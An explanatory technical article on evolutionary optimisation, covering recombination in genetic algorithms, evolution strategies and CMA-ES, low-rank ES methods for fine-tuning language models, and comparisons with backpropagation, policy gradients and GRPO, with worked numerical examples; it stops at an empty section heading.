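Crossover can only rearrange the bits the parents have. If every string has a zero in position 6, only a mutation can put a one there. Crossover can also separate bits that work well together. According to Goldberg and Deb, a group of bits spreads if its growth factor under selection, multiplied by its chance of surviving crossover and mutation intact, is more than 1. With two-way tournaments, selection roughly doubles the number of copies of a rare group that belongs to the best candidates in each generation, so the group can spread as long as it survives more than half the time.

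### What recombination adds

The physicist David MacKay compared how populations adapt with and without recombination in a 1999 paper and again in his 2003 textbook, *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. In his model, each organism is a string of *G* bits, and its fitness is the number of correct bits. The population doubles in each generation and the better half survives. Starting from random bits, getting one position right throughout the population counts as one bit of information. MacKay found that a population without recombination gains at most about one bit per generation over most of its history, while one with recombination can gain on the order of √*G* bits per generation.

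Crossover matters because it restores some of the variation that selection removes. If genomes have *G* = 10,000 bits, half of them right on average, and the bits are well mixed, the number of right bits has a standard deviation of 50. The better half of the population averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting it gains 40 right bits in one generation. Mating between the survivors then produces new combinations, some of them better than either parent. Because this restores only part of the variation, the next gains are nearer 30. At MacKay's rates, the population would get almost every bit right in about 250 generations.

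Without recombination, the same population would need more than 5,000. Useful mutations that arise in different strings cannot be combined, so the strings' descendants compete until one line is left, and the other lines' improvements are lost. String B in the first section disappeared this way, along with its 1 in position 6.

Recombination also lets a population tolerate more mutation. Mutation at rate *u* damages about *uG* bits per generation in a nearly perfect string. *G* cannot be much larger than 1/*u* if selection can repair only about one bit per generation, but the limit rises to about 1/*u*² if selection can repair about √*G* bits. An informal simulation gave a similar result. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an essay that had argued for a much tighter limit, has an addendum about a program in which each pair of parents has four children and the top half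 survives. The program's results did not match the essay's limit, and Wei Dai, who rewrote the program, reported that the amount of information the population could maintain grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate.

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a postscript to his 1995 paper of the same name, Worden (2022) discusses MacKay's work and restates a limit of a small fraction of a bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. The two results may measure different quantities, since Worden's limit applies to the genetic information expressed in part of an organism's phenotype (its observable features), whereas MacKay counts positions in the genome.

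For genetic algorithms, the more important restriction is MacKay's assumption that each bit contributes to fitness separately. Suppose instead that two positions score well only if they hold the same value. Parents with 11 and 00 both do well, but a child that takes one bit from each gets 10 or 01 and does badly. The designer can place such bits side by side in the string so that a one-point or two-point cut seldom falls between them, but this requires knowing in advance which bits depend on one another.

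## Evolution strategies: turning many scores into one parameter update

A genetic algorithm selects among its candidates, whereas a modern evolution strategy (ES) combines their scores into one update to a single list of parameters, θ. The opening example did this for a single number, using two probes. The same rule works for any number of parameters and doesn't require a formula for the scorer.

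### Deriving the update

Let *f*(θ) be the score of the parameters θ. An ES makes each candidate by adding random noise, θ + σε, where ε comes from a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the perturbation. Its aim is to raise the average score of these candidates:

J(θ) = E[*f*(θ + σε)].

With one parameter, and with *z* standing for the candidate θ + σε, this average is an integral:

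J(θ) = ∫ *f*(*z*) *p*(*z*) d*z*, where *p*(*z*) = e^(−(*z* − θ)²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)).

θ appears only in *p*, the bell curve centred on θ. Moving θ changes how often each candidate turns up, but a given candidate's score stays the same, so there is no need to differentiate *f*. The derivative of *p*(*z*) with respect to θ is *p*(*z*)(*z* − θ)/σ². Since *z* − θ = σε, this equals *p*(*z*)ε/σ, and putting it into the integral gives

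dJ/dθ = E[ε *f*(θ + σε)]/σ.

The ES replaces the expectation with an average over the candidates it has scored. With many parameters, ε is a list of independent random numbers, one per parameter, and the formula gives a slope for each parameter. Together, these slopes form the gradient, which the ES multiplies by a learning rate and adds to θ.

For example, when *f*(*x*) = −*x*² at *x* = 2, with σ = 0.1 and the opposite perturbations ε = +1 and ε = −1, the candidates 2.1 and 1.9 score −4.41 and −3.61, as the two probes did in the opening example. The formula gives (−4.41 + 3.61)/(2 × 0.1) = −4, which is again the exact derivative.

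The result for this function is always −4ε², so it varies from pair to pair. A pair at ε = ±0.5 gives −1, and a pair at ε = ±2 gives −16. The average of ε² is 1, so the average over many random pairs is −4.

Single candidates give far noisier estimates. The candidate at 2.1 alone gives −44.1, and the one at 1.9 gives +36.1. These estimates are large only because both scores are near −4. Subtracting a fixed baseline from every score doesn't change the expected update, because ε averages zero. With a baseline of −4, the two estimates become −4.1 and −3.9. Scoring candidates in opposite pairs helps in the same way, because whatever the two scores have in common cancels out.

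### A slope where there was none

Suppose the score is 0 when *x* is negative and 1 otherwise, like a test that a candidate either fails or passes. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so gradient descent starting from *x* = −0.1 would never move.

When an ES has θ = −0.1 and σ = 0.1, a candidate passes if ε is at least 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. At θ = −0.09, the pass rate would be 18.4%. The average score therefore has a slope of about 2.4 at θ = −0.1, where the original score has none. The ES can estimate this slope because every passing candidate has a positive ε. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes J as a Gaussian-blurred version of the original score.

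The blur extends only a few multiples of σ from the passing threshold. From θ = −0.5, with σ still at 0.1, about 1 candidate in 3.5 million would pass, so the ES's scores would almost always all be zero. Raising σ to 0.5 would bring the pass rate back to 15.9%.

### High ground with high ground around it

An ES adjusts θ to raise the average score of the candidates around it, so a high score surrounded by low ones adds little. For example, the score might be 10 on a spike 0.02 wide, 6 on a distant plateau 1 wide, and zero everywhere else. With σ = 0.1, only 8% of the candidates centred on the spike land on it, so their average score is 0.8, while candidates centred on the plateau average 6. With σ = 0.002, nearly all the candidates centred on the spike would land on it, and their average would be about 10.

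*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compares ES with finite differences, a method that estimates the slope at one point from tiny probes. In one of the paper's artificial landscapes, the score depends on two parameters and rises towards the centre, except in a small hole at the centre where it is zero. With σ = 0.16, ES settled in the middle of the hole, where its own θ scored zero but most of its candidates landed on the high ring around the hole. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as finite differences did. The larger σ would therefore be a poor choice here for a user who wants one good θ at the end.

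On another landscape, a path that rose but grew narrower, an ES with σ = 0.12 stalled, while the point method followed the path to the end. On a slope interrupted by a band of zero scores, an ES with σ = 0.18 crossed the band because some of its candidates had already landed on the far side. When there was nothing beyond the band, the ES stayed where it was. The point method could cross only with strong momentum (a rule that keeps part of the previous step's direction), and it then also ran off the edge when the far side was empty.

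Lehman and colleagues found the same tendency in a simulated walking robot controlled by a network of about 167,000 weights. They trained ten networks to about the same score with each of three methods: ES, a genetic algorithm, and TRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that doesn't perturb the weights. They then made 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of each network and compared the median copy's score with the original's. The ES networks kept significantly more of their score than the others did. This is partly expected, because the test perturbations were the same size as those used in ES training. They leave open whether ES networks also cope better with other disturbances, such as noise in the robot's surroundings.

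### How large a step

The best σ changes during a search. Suppose θ has 100 parameters and is at distance 1 from the single peak of a score that falls off smoothly in every direction. The search tries one mutation at a time and keeps only improvements, as in the wind tunnel. With σ = 0.001, about 48% of mutations improve the score, but only slightly. With σ = 0.05, fewer than 1% improve it. With σ = 0.01, about 31% do, and the average progress per attempt is about five times that at 0.001 and more than ten times that at 0.05. Once θ is within 0.1 of the peak, however, a mutation with σ = 0.01 almost never improves the score.

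Rechenberg's *one-fifth success rule* adjusts σ based on the fraction of recent mutations that were improvements. If the fraction is above one fifth, the steps are probably too small, so the rule raises σ; if it is below one fifth, the rule lowers σ. The rule doesn't require knowing the distance to the peak. It can fail on a step function, where a flat stretch gives no improvements at any small σ, so the rule shrinks σ when a larger one would help.

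Another method, *self-adaptation*, gives each candidate its own σ, which mutates and passes to its offspring along with the other parameters. A σ that tends to produce good offspring spreads because they inherit it. The drawback, as Lehman and colleagues note, is that a tiny σ can protect a candidate's score by keeping its offspring nearly identical to it.

### Learning the shape of the cloud

A single σ produces a round cloud of candidates, which works badly if the score is much more sensitive to some parameters than to others. If a change of 0.01 in one parameter matters as much as a change of 1 in another, a round cloud small enough for the first is a hundred times too small for the second. The *covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy* (CMA-ES) instead learns a cloud that can be stretched and tilted. The cloud's covariance matrix, C, describes how widely each parameter varies and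 which parameters tend to change together.

In each generation, CMA-ES draws candidates from the cloud and ranks them by score. It moves the centre to a weighted average of the best μ candidates, in which, according to *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014), the top-ranked ones usually count most. It then updates the covariance matrix, which *CMA-ES with Two-Point Step-Size Adaptation* (2008) writes as

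C ← (1 − *c*₁ − *c*_μ)C + *c*₁ **pp**ᵀ + *c*_μ Σ *w*ᵢ**y**ᵢ**y**ᵢᵀ.

The first term keeps most of the old matrix. In the last term, **y**ᵢ is the step from the old centre to the *i*-th best candidate, in units of σ, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. If a successful step was (3, 1), then **yy**ᵀ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and 3 in the other two places. Adding this matrix makes the first parameter vary more and the two parameters more likely to rise or fall together.

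The step (−3, −1) gives the same matrix, so the last term cannot show whether the centre is moving steadily in one direction or going back and forth. The middle term does show this, because **p**, called the *evolution path*, is a running sum of the centre's recent moves, in which opposite moves cancel.

CMA-ES uses another such path to control σ. Ten steps of length 1 in the same direction add up to a path of length 10, while ten unrelated steps in a space of many dimensions add up to about √10, or 3.2. The algorithm increases σ when the path is longer than unrelated steps would make it and reduces σ when it is shorter. Nikolaus Hansen's tutorial, *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), explains why the covariance update cannot do this by itself. The update enlarges the cloud in only one direction for each selected step, and even its highest reliable learning rate is too low to adjust the overall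 scale quickly enough. With the 2008 settings, *c*₁ is at most about 0.0002 for 100 parameters.

Salimans and colleagues call CMA-ES extremely successful on problems of low to medium dimension. But for a network with 7 billion weights, its covariance matrix C would have about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ distinct entries, far too many to store.

*Natural evolution strategies* take a more general approach. They treat the whole cloud as the thing to optimise and follow the gradient of the average score with respect to both its centre and its spread. The derivation above also works for σ, and gives

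dJ/dσ = E[(ε² − 1) *f*(θ + σε)]/σ.

σ grows if the distant candidates (ε² above 1) score better than the near ones. For *f*(*x*) = −*x*², the formula gives −2σ, so the cloud always shrinks. On the step function, the cloud widens when θ is on the failing side. "Natural" refers to the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution of candidates. Moving the centre by 0.1 changes the distribution a lot when σ = 0.01, but negligibly when σ = 10.

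### From simulated robots to language models

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI simplified natural evolution strategies by drawing perturbations from a Gaussian with the same fixed σ in every direction, since adapting σ had not helped. They used this method to train networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. To reduce noise, they scored perturbations in opposite pairs and replaced the scores with ranks.

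Their most influential idea was a way to reduce communication between computers. A random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, its *seed*. If every computer knows the others' seeds, each can reconstruct all the perturbations, and they need to exchange only one score per candidate. With 1,440 parallel workers, Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. On Atari, an hour of ES used about as much computation as the published one-day runs of A3C, a reinforcement-learning method, and did better on 23 games and worse on 28. But ES needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C on most games. On some games ES failed at first because randomly perturbed networks chose the same action whatever was on the screen, so their scores didn't show which perturbations were better. Changing how the networks normalised their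 inputs fixed this.

These networks were tiny by the standards of language models, and for years researchers assumed that random perturbations would be hopeless with billions of parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, nevertheless fine-tuned every weight of existing models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 30 perturbed copies per update. Each iteration runs as follows:

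1. Draw 30 random seeds.
2. For each seed, go through the model layer by layer and add σ times the noise that the seed generates.
3. Let the perturbed model answer the training questions, and record its average reward, R.
4. Reset the generator to the same seed and subtract the same noise, which restores the original weights.
5. Convert the 30 rewards to z-scores, Z.
6. Regenerate each perturbation ε from its seed, and add α × Zε/30 to the weights, where α is the learning rate.

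Here α absorbs the 1/σ from the derivation. The perturbed models always choose the most probable next token, so differences in reward come from the weights and not from random sampling. Storing thirty perturbations would take thirty times as much memory as the model, but with seeds the procedure needs extra memory for only one layer of noise. It also needs no backward pass. Qiu and colleagues left out opposite pairs, ranks and other common refinements to keep the method simple, and on an arithmetic puzzle it still beat GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

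It is unclear why 30 copies are enough. Thirty directions cover a tiny part of a space with billions of dimensions, and earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for far smaller networks. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may depend on relatively few effective dimensions. They also suspect that the reward changes abruptly as the weights change and that averaging over perturbations smooths it, as in the step function. They say direct evidence for this is still missing.

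### Cheaper perturbations

Small populations suit this method partly because large ones are slow. A graphics processor (GPU) works fastest when it loads a matrix of weights once and applies it to many inputs. In an ordinary ES, every candidate has different weights, so the processor must load or generate a new matrix for each one and spends most of its time moving data.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, avoid this by restricting the form of the noise. Their method, EGGROLL, perturbs a weight matrix with the product of two thin matrices, E = ABᵀ/√*r*, where A and B have *r* columns each. With *r* = 1, the perturbation is a column of random numbers times a row of random numbers. For example, the column (1, −2) times the row (3, 0.5) gives a matrix with rows (3, 0.5) and (−6, −1). The second row is a multiple of the first, so the matrix has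 *rank* one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-one perturbation needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

The greater saving comes in running the model. For weights M and an input *u*, a candidate's layer computes

(M + σE)*u* = M*u* + (σ/√*r*) A(Bᵀ*u*).

All candidates share M, so the processor can calculate the first term for the whole population in one large operation. The second term is a small correction for each candidate. Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL runs at up to 91% of the speed of the unperturbed model processing a batch of inputs, and that with large populations it trains billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES.

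The final update can still have full rank because it is a weighted sum of many different rank-one matrices. Across 16 reinforcement-learning environments, EGGROLL did better than the 2017 method in seven, about as well in seven and worse in two.

Sarkar and colleagues used this speed to train a language model that would be hard to train with backpropagation. All its weights are 8-bit integers, and it has no activation functions, the non-linear functions that normally let a network compute more than a linear formula. Its only non-linearity comes from clipping numbers that leave the 8-bit range. The model is small, with 6 layers of width 256, and learned from scratch to predict text one character at a time. Each update used only 16 text sequences, while the population ranged from 2 to 1,048,576.

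The largest population reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer (the standard language-model design) of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation with the same batch size. A population of 2 did far worse, so training from scratch seems to need large populations, even though Qiu and colleagues could fine-tune with 30. The largest run fit on a single GPU but took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer. The two models also differ in design, so the gap in loss doesn't measure the training methods alone. The run shows that an ES can train a network without usable derivatives, and that extra computation can partly make up for a small batch of data.

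### Bias in the low-rank update

EGGROLL multiplies each perturbation by its score, as in the derivation, but its perturbations are products of two random vectors and don't follow a bell curve. The step that turned the derivative of *p* into *p*ε/σ works only for a bell curve. Kaya and Hashemi (September 2026) found in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the method's average update is instead the gradient of the smoothed score after a filter that weakens some components more than others.

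Suppose the score is a wave over a 2 by 2 weight matrix. It depends on the two diagonal entries and varies twice as fast with the second as with the first, so the gradient's components are in the ratio 1 to 2. With rank one and σ = 1, the filter multiplies the first component by 1/2 and the second by 1/5. The ratio becomes 0.5 to 0.4, and the update points in a different direction. With σ = 0.001, both factors are within a few millionths of 1. Kaya and Hashemi show that the bias vanishes for any rank *r* and any σ if the score is a quadratic function of the weights. Otherwise, its leading term is proportional to σ²/*r*.

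They construct a score from cosine waves over a 2 by 2 matrix, with a peak that repels the search. The peak is a local maximum of both the original score and its smoothed version. But with rank one, σ = 1 and a learning rate of 1, a small displacement in one direction grows by about 2.9% per update on average. With rank two, the search returns to the peak. The example shows that rank-one EGGROLL is not guaranteed in general to settle at a maximum, but it depends on perturbations that are large compared with the waves.

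The bias was hard to detect in a real language model. Kaya and Hashemi perturbed small blocks of Qwen3-0.6B and compared the average update with the gradient from backpropagation. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was between 0.980 and 0.984 at every rank they tried. In fine-tuning runs, rank eight had no consistent advantage over rank one and took 12–25% longer per iteration. Changing σ had a much larger effect than changing the rank. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70–100%.

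### Noise, and one evaluation per direction

A finite population also adds random error. If the score is locally linear, the expected squared error of an estimate from one opposite pair, for an *m* by *n* matrix, is the squared length of the gradient times

*mn* + 1 + 2(*m* + *n* + 1)/*r*.

Ordinary ES has the first two terms, and low rank adds the third. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with rank-one noise, the third term is 16,386 and the other two total about 16.8 million, so the increase is 0.098%. For a 16 by 16 block the predicted increase is 26%, close to what Kaya and Hashemi measured. Using rank-one noise on wide matrices therefore does almost no harm, but only because ordinary ES is already so noisy.

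EGGROLL reduces noise by scoring pairs of opposite perturbations, which takes two evaluations for each random direction. Kaya and Hashemi's variant, LOO-ROLL, uses one evaluation per direction and subtracts a baseline, the average score of all the other candidates ("LOO" stands for leave-one-out). If four candidates score 3, 5, 6 and 10, the baseline for the last one is 4.67 and its adjusted score is 5.33. Because a candidate's own perturbation doesn't affect its baseline, the expected update stays the same, apart from a small effect of later rescaling. LOO-ROLL can try twice as many directions with the same number of evaluations, which cut the squared error by 49–50% in tests on transformer blocks.

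Kaya and Hashemi compared the two methods in fourteen settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and five paired runs in each setting. When both had the same amount of time, LOO-ROLL was significantly better in eleven settings, or nine after correcting for multiple tests, and significantly worse in none. The table gives results on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500.

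| Model and test | EGGROLL | LOO-ROLL, same time | Difference with the same number of evaluations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B, GSM8K | 18.5% | 22.7% | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 38.1% | 63.0% | −4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 65.9% | 80.0% | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 71.2% | 79.1% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 44.7% | 52.8% | +0.6 |

The last column shows that the more accurate updates did little by themselves to improve results. With the same number of evaluations, thirteen of the fourteen differences were too small or too variable to establish which method was better. The exception was a 0.6-point gain on MATH-500. The large gains came from fitting more updates into the same time. On MATH-500, the 14-billion-parameter model completed an average of about 523 updates with LOO-ROLL in roughly 29 hours, compared with 200 with EGGROLL. All the runs used EGGROLL's learning rate,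 so LOO-ROLL might gain more with its own tuning if its less noisy updates allow larger steps.

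## Gradient descent and reinforcement learning compared with evolution strategies

An evolution strategy uses only the parameters it tried and their scores. Gradient descent also uses the network's intermediate calculations to work out how each parameter affected the score.

### What backpropagation adds to a score

*Backpropagation* finds the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards, from the loss to the first layer. Take a network with two weights, *w*₁ = 0.5 and *w*₂ = 3. It multiplies its input, 2, by *w*₁ to get a hidden value, *h* = 1, and then multiplies *h* by *w*₂ to get its output, 3. If the correct output is 5, the squared error is (3 − 5)² = 4. The backward pass goes as follows:

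1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4.
2. The output is *w*₂*h*, so the derivative with respect to *w*₂ is −4 × 1 = −4.
3. For the same reason, the derivative with respect to *h* is −4 × 3 = −12.
4. *h* is 2*w*₁, so the derivative with respect to *w*₁ is −12 × 2 = −24.

Both weights should increase, and a small change in *w*₁ affects the loss six times as much as the same change in *w*₂. The loss value of 4 doesn't contain this information, so an ES would have to get it by perturbing the weights and comparing several scores.

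The advantage grows with the size of the network, because one backward pass computes the gradient for every weight and takes only about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Backpropagation does need extra memory to store intermediate results such as *h* until the backward pass uses them.

Backpropagation also needs a derivative at every step between the weights and the loss. Next-token prediction meets this condition because its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Scoring a model's program with a unit test does not meet it, because a slight change in the weights either leaves the program unchanged or turns it into a different one.

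### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning gets around the missing derivative by differentiating the probability of an answer instead of its reward. Let π_θ(*y*) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives the answer *y*, and R(*y*) the reward for that answer. The average reward is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(*y*) R(*y*),

summed over all possible answers. As in the derivation for ES, θ affects only the probabilities, so the gradient is Σ R(*y*) ∇π_θ(*y*). Because ∇ log π = ∇π/π, we can write this as an average over the model's own answers:

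∇J = E[R(*y*) ∇ log π_θ(*y*)].

This is the *policy gradient* (a "policy" is a model that chooses actions). Backpropagation can calculate ∇ log π_θ(*y*) because the probability of an answer is a differentiable function of the weights. The scorer only has to supply a number.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and two possible answers, a right one with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and a wrong one with probability 1 − *p*. The derivative of log *p* is 1 − *p*, and the derivative of log(1 − *p*) is −*p*. Each sampled answer contributes its reward times the derivative of its log probability. At *p* = 0.2, a right answer with reward 1 contributes 0.8 and a wrong answer with reward 0 contributes nothing. The average contribution is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is also the derivative of the average reward. Subtracting a baseline of 0.2 from each reward makes the contributions 0.64 and 0.04. The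 average is still 0.16, but wrong answers now change the parameter too.

The policy gradient and the evolution strategies (ES) update are both averages of directions in parameter space, each weighted by a score. ES picks its directions at random, and only the scores depend on the task. The policy gradient uses backpropagation to compute the exact direction that makes each sampled answer more probable, so its only randomness comes from sampling the answers.

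The score is still crude. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token gets the same reward, including tokens in a mistaken step when the final answer is correct.

### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from other answers to the same prompt. Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024, as a simpler form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which usually trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO samples *G* answers, scores them and converts the rewards to z-scores, called *advantages*:

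A_i = (r_i − mean)/(standard deviation).

If two of eight answers are correct, with reward 1, and six are wrong, with reward 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the two correct answers more probable and the other six less probable. The advantages depend heavily on how many answers succeed:

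| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight answers have the same score, every reward equals the mean, so the numerators and the standard deviation are all zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All the advantages are then zero, and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. This happens often on very hard or very easy questions. If the model answers correctly with probability *p*, all eight answers get the same score with probability *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. That is under 1% at *p* = 0.5, but 43% at 0.1 or 0.9 and 92% at 0.01 or 0.99.

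Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, write the full GRPO objective, for whole answers, as

(1/*G*) Σ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − *c*, 1 + *c*) A_i) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here ρ_i is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The ratio starts at 1, where the gradient of ρ_i A_i is A_i ∇ log π_θ, the policy gradient with the advantage in place of the reward. The ratio changes because the trainer usually makes several updates from one batch of answers. With *c* = 0.2, the clipping removes the incentive to push further once a correct answer has become 20% more probable or a wrong one 20% less probable, because the old sample is then a poor guide to what the new model would do.

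A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so in a group with two correct answers, the advantage is +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each incorrect one. If all the answers in a group get the same score, their advantages are still zero.

### The KL penalty

The last term of the objective penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model training started from. The KL divergence D_KL is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the new model's answers. If the reference model chose evenly between two answers and the new model picks one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. If the reference model picked that answer only 0.1% of the time, the divergence is 5.9. The penalty is therefore small when the model becomes more consistent, but large when it adopts an answer the reference model almost never gave.

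Trainers estimate the divergence from sampled answers. Abdi and colleagues use *x* − log *x* − 1, where *x* is π_ref/π_θ for a sampled answer. This is zero when both models give the answer the same probability and positive otherwise. The average of *x* over the new model's answers is 1, so the average of the expression equals the average of −log *x*, which is the divergence.

The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalises divergence from the original model. The distribution that maximises average reward minus β times this divergence is each answer's original probability times e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a nonsense answer starts with a probability of one in a million but earns 1 point more than any sensible answer. With β = 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability reaches about 2%.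 With β = 0.05, the factor is e²⁰ and its probability reaches 99.8%. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so these figures don't carry over directly, but they illustrate how halving β can turn a rare fault into normal behaviour.

The penalty can also prevent useful changes. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) sets its weight, β, to zero in its GRPO runs and describes this as common practice. TRL, a widely used training library, also sets β to zero by default.

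### When random mutation follows the gradient

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021) showed in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that, in the limit of small mutations, even a search that only accepts or rejects mutations is equivalent on average to gradient descent. The search adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each weight and keeps the result only if the loss falls. If the mutation is small, the change in loss depends only on how far the mutation moves along the gradient, so the search keeps the half of all mutations that go downhill. Movements perpendicular to the gradient are equally likely in either direction, so they average to zero. The average movement per attempt is therefore straight down the gradient, with a length of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

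This length doesn't depend on how steep the slope is, unlike that of a normal gradient step. A search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate behaves more like ordinary gradient descent. One such search accepts a rise of Δ in the loss with probability e^(−Δ/*T*), where *T* is a constant called the temperature. When the typical Δ is much smaller than *T*, the average step is σ²/(2*T*) times the negative gradient, so a slope twice as steep gives a step twice as long.

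The equivalence fails if mutations are too large for the curvature of the loss. If all *n* weights have curvature *k*, a random mutation raises the loss by about σ²*nk*/2 whatever its direction. Its movement along a gradient of length *g* typically changes the loss by σ*g*, so the curvature is negligible only if σ is much smaller than 2*g*/(*nk*). In the earlier example with 100 parameters at distance 1 from a smooth peak, 2*g*/(*nk*) is about 0.02, which is why mutations with σ = 0.05 almost never helped.

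The argument is also not useful for a pass-or-fail score, which has no gradient to follow. It also doesn't cover crossover, because a child of two distant parents is not a small change from either parent.

Even where the equivalence holds, a single run can differ greatly from gradient descent. In a network with a million weights, one mutation has a length of about 1,000σ, but the average progress along the gradient is only 0.4σ. The sideways movements accumulate within a run and cancel out only when averaged over many independent runs.

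### Accuracy on the same tasks

The first large comparisons of ES and GRPO on language models used Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, it can make 17 from 49, 41 and 73 with 49 − (73 − 41). The results conflict on which method is better. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a range where Qiu and colleagues tried several GRPO implementations.

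| Model | Comparison | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 13.9–27.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 13.0–14.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Hoy and colleagues | 78.6 | 74.5 |

The figures from Qiu and colleagues come from the latest version of their paper. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO reached 13.9% or 14.8% with one code base, depending on the group size, and 27.8% with another, VERL. Changing the software alone therefore removed more than half of the gap between GRPO and ES. Dr. GRPO reached 31.0%.

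Abdi and colleagues took the ES code from that work and also used VERL, but their accuracy was 28.6 points higher for GRPO than in the other VERL runs and 15.7 points higher for ES. For GRPO, they sampled 30 answers per prompt instead of 8 and used different batch sizes. For ES, they changed the numerical format of the weights and added Qwen's chat template, the standard text that marks whose turn it is, which improved accuracy on this task. They also reported each run's best accuracy on validation problems, whereas Qiu and colleagues tested their ES models after a fixed 500 iterations. Nobody has separated the effects of these choices, but their combined effect is much larger than the 3.4-point gap between ES and GRPO in the second comparison.

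The Llama results are more informative, because the two ES scores are nearly equal while the GRPO scores differ by more than 20 points. The most likely explanation is that GRPO was poorly configured for this task in the first comparison. Qiu and colleagues searched for good settings for the weaker GRPO code base, but ran VERL with default settings for mathematics. They also used one ES configuration for all seven models, which supports their claim that ES needs less tuning but doesn't show that ES beats well-tuned GRPO.

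GRPO also scored slightly higher on most of the other tasks that Abdi and colleagues tried. On three sets of mathematics problems, it led by 3 to 4 points with Qwen. With Llama, it led by 0.3 and 3.4 points on two of the sets, and ES led by 1.4 points on the third. They summarize the results as ES coming within 3–4 points of GRPO on both models, but this omits the 22-point gap on Countdown with Llama.

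Hoy and colleagues found the opposite order on Qwen3-4B. After 100 iterations, ES was ahead of GRPO on three of their four tasks and 6.8 points behind on the fourth, a set of chemistry questions. After 300 iterations, it was ahead on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. But the training budgets were very unequal. If each of the 30 perturbed copies answers all 200 training prompts in every iteration, 300 iterations require 1.8 million answers. GRPO's 20 passes through the same prompts, with eight answers each, require 32,000. GRPO also runs backward passes, but these add far too little compute to offset a 56-fold difference in the number of answers.

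Qiu and colleagues claim only that ES is competitive on harder mathematics. They compared an ES-trained 7-billion-parameter model with three published models of the same size trained with PPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO. They had no separate validation set, so they picked ES checkpoints by their scores on the test benchmarks, which biases those scores upwards.

Which method does better can also depend on the measure. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports that GRPO is stronger at Pass@1 (the chance that a single answer is correct), while ES gains more at Pass@K (the chance that at least one of K answers is correct). GRPO can raise Pass@1 by concentrating probability on answers that the model already favours, which makes its answers less varied.

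There is also a theoretical reason to expect ES to do better on some tasks and reinforcement learning on others. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, in which the amount of exploration needed grows with the square of the number of parameters when exploring in parameter space, and with the fourth power of the number of steps before the reward when exploring through actions. This would favour ES for small models that write long answers. But a dependence on the raw parameter count would make ES impractical at 7 billion parameters, and ES evidently works at that size.

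### The conciseness experiment

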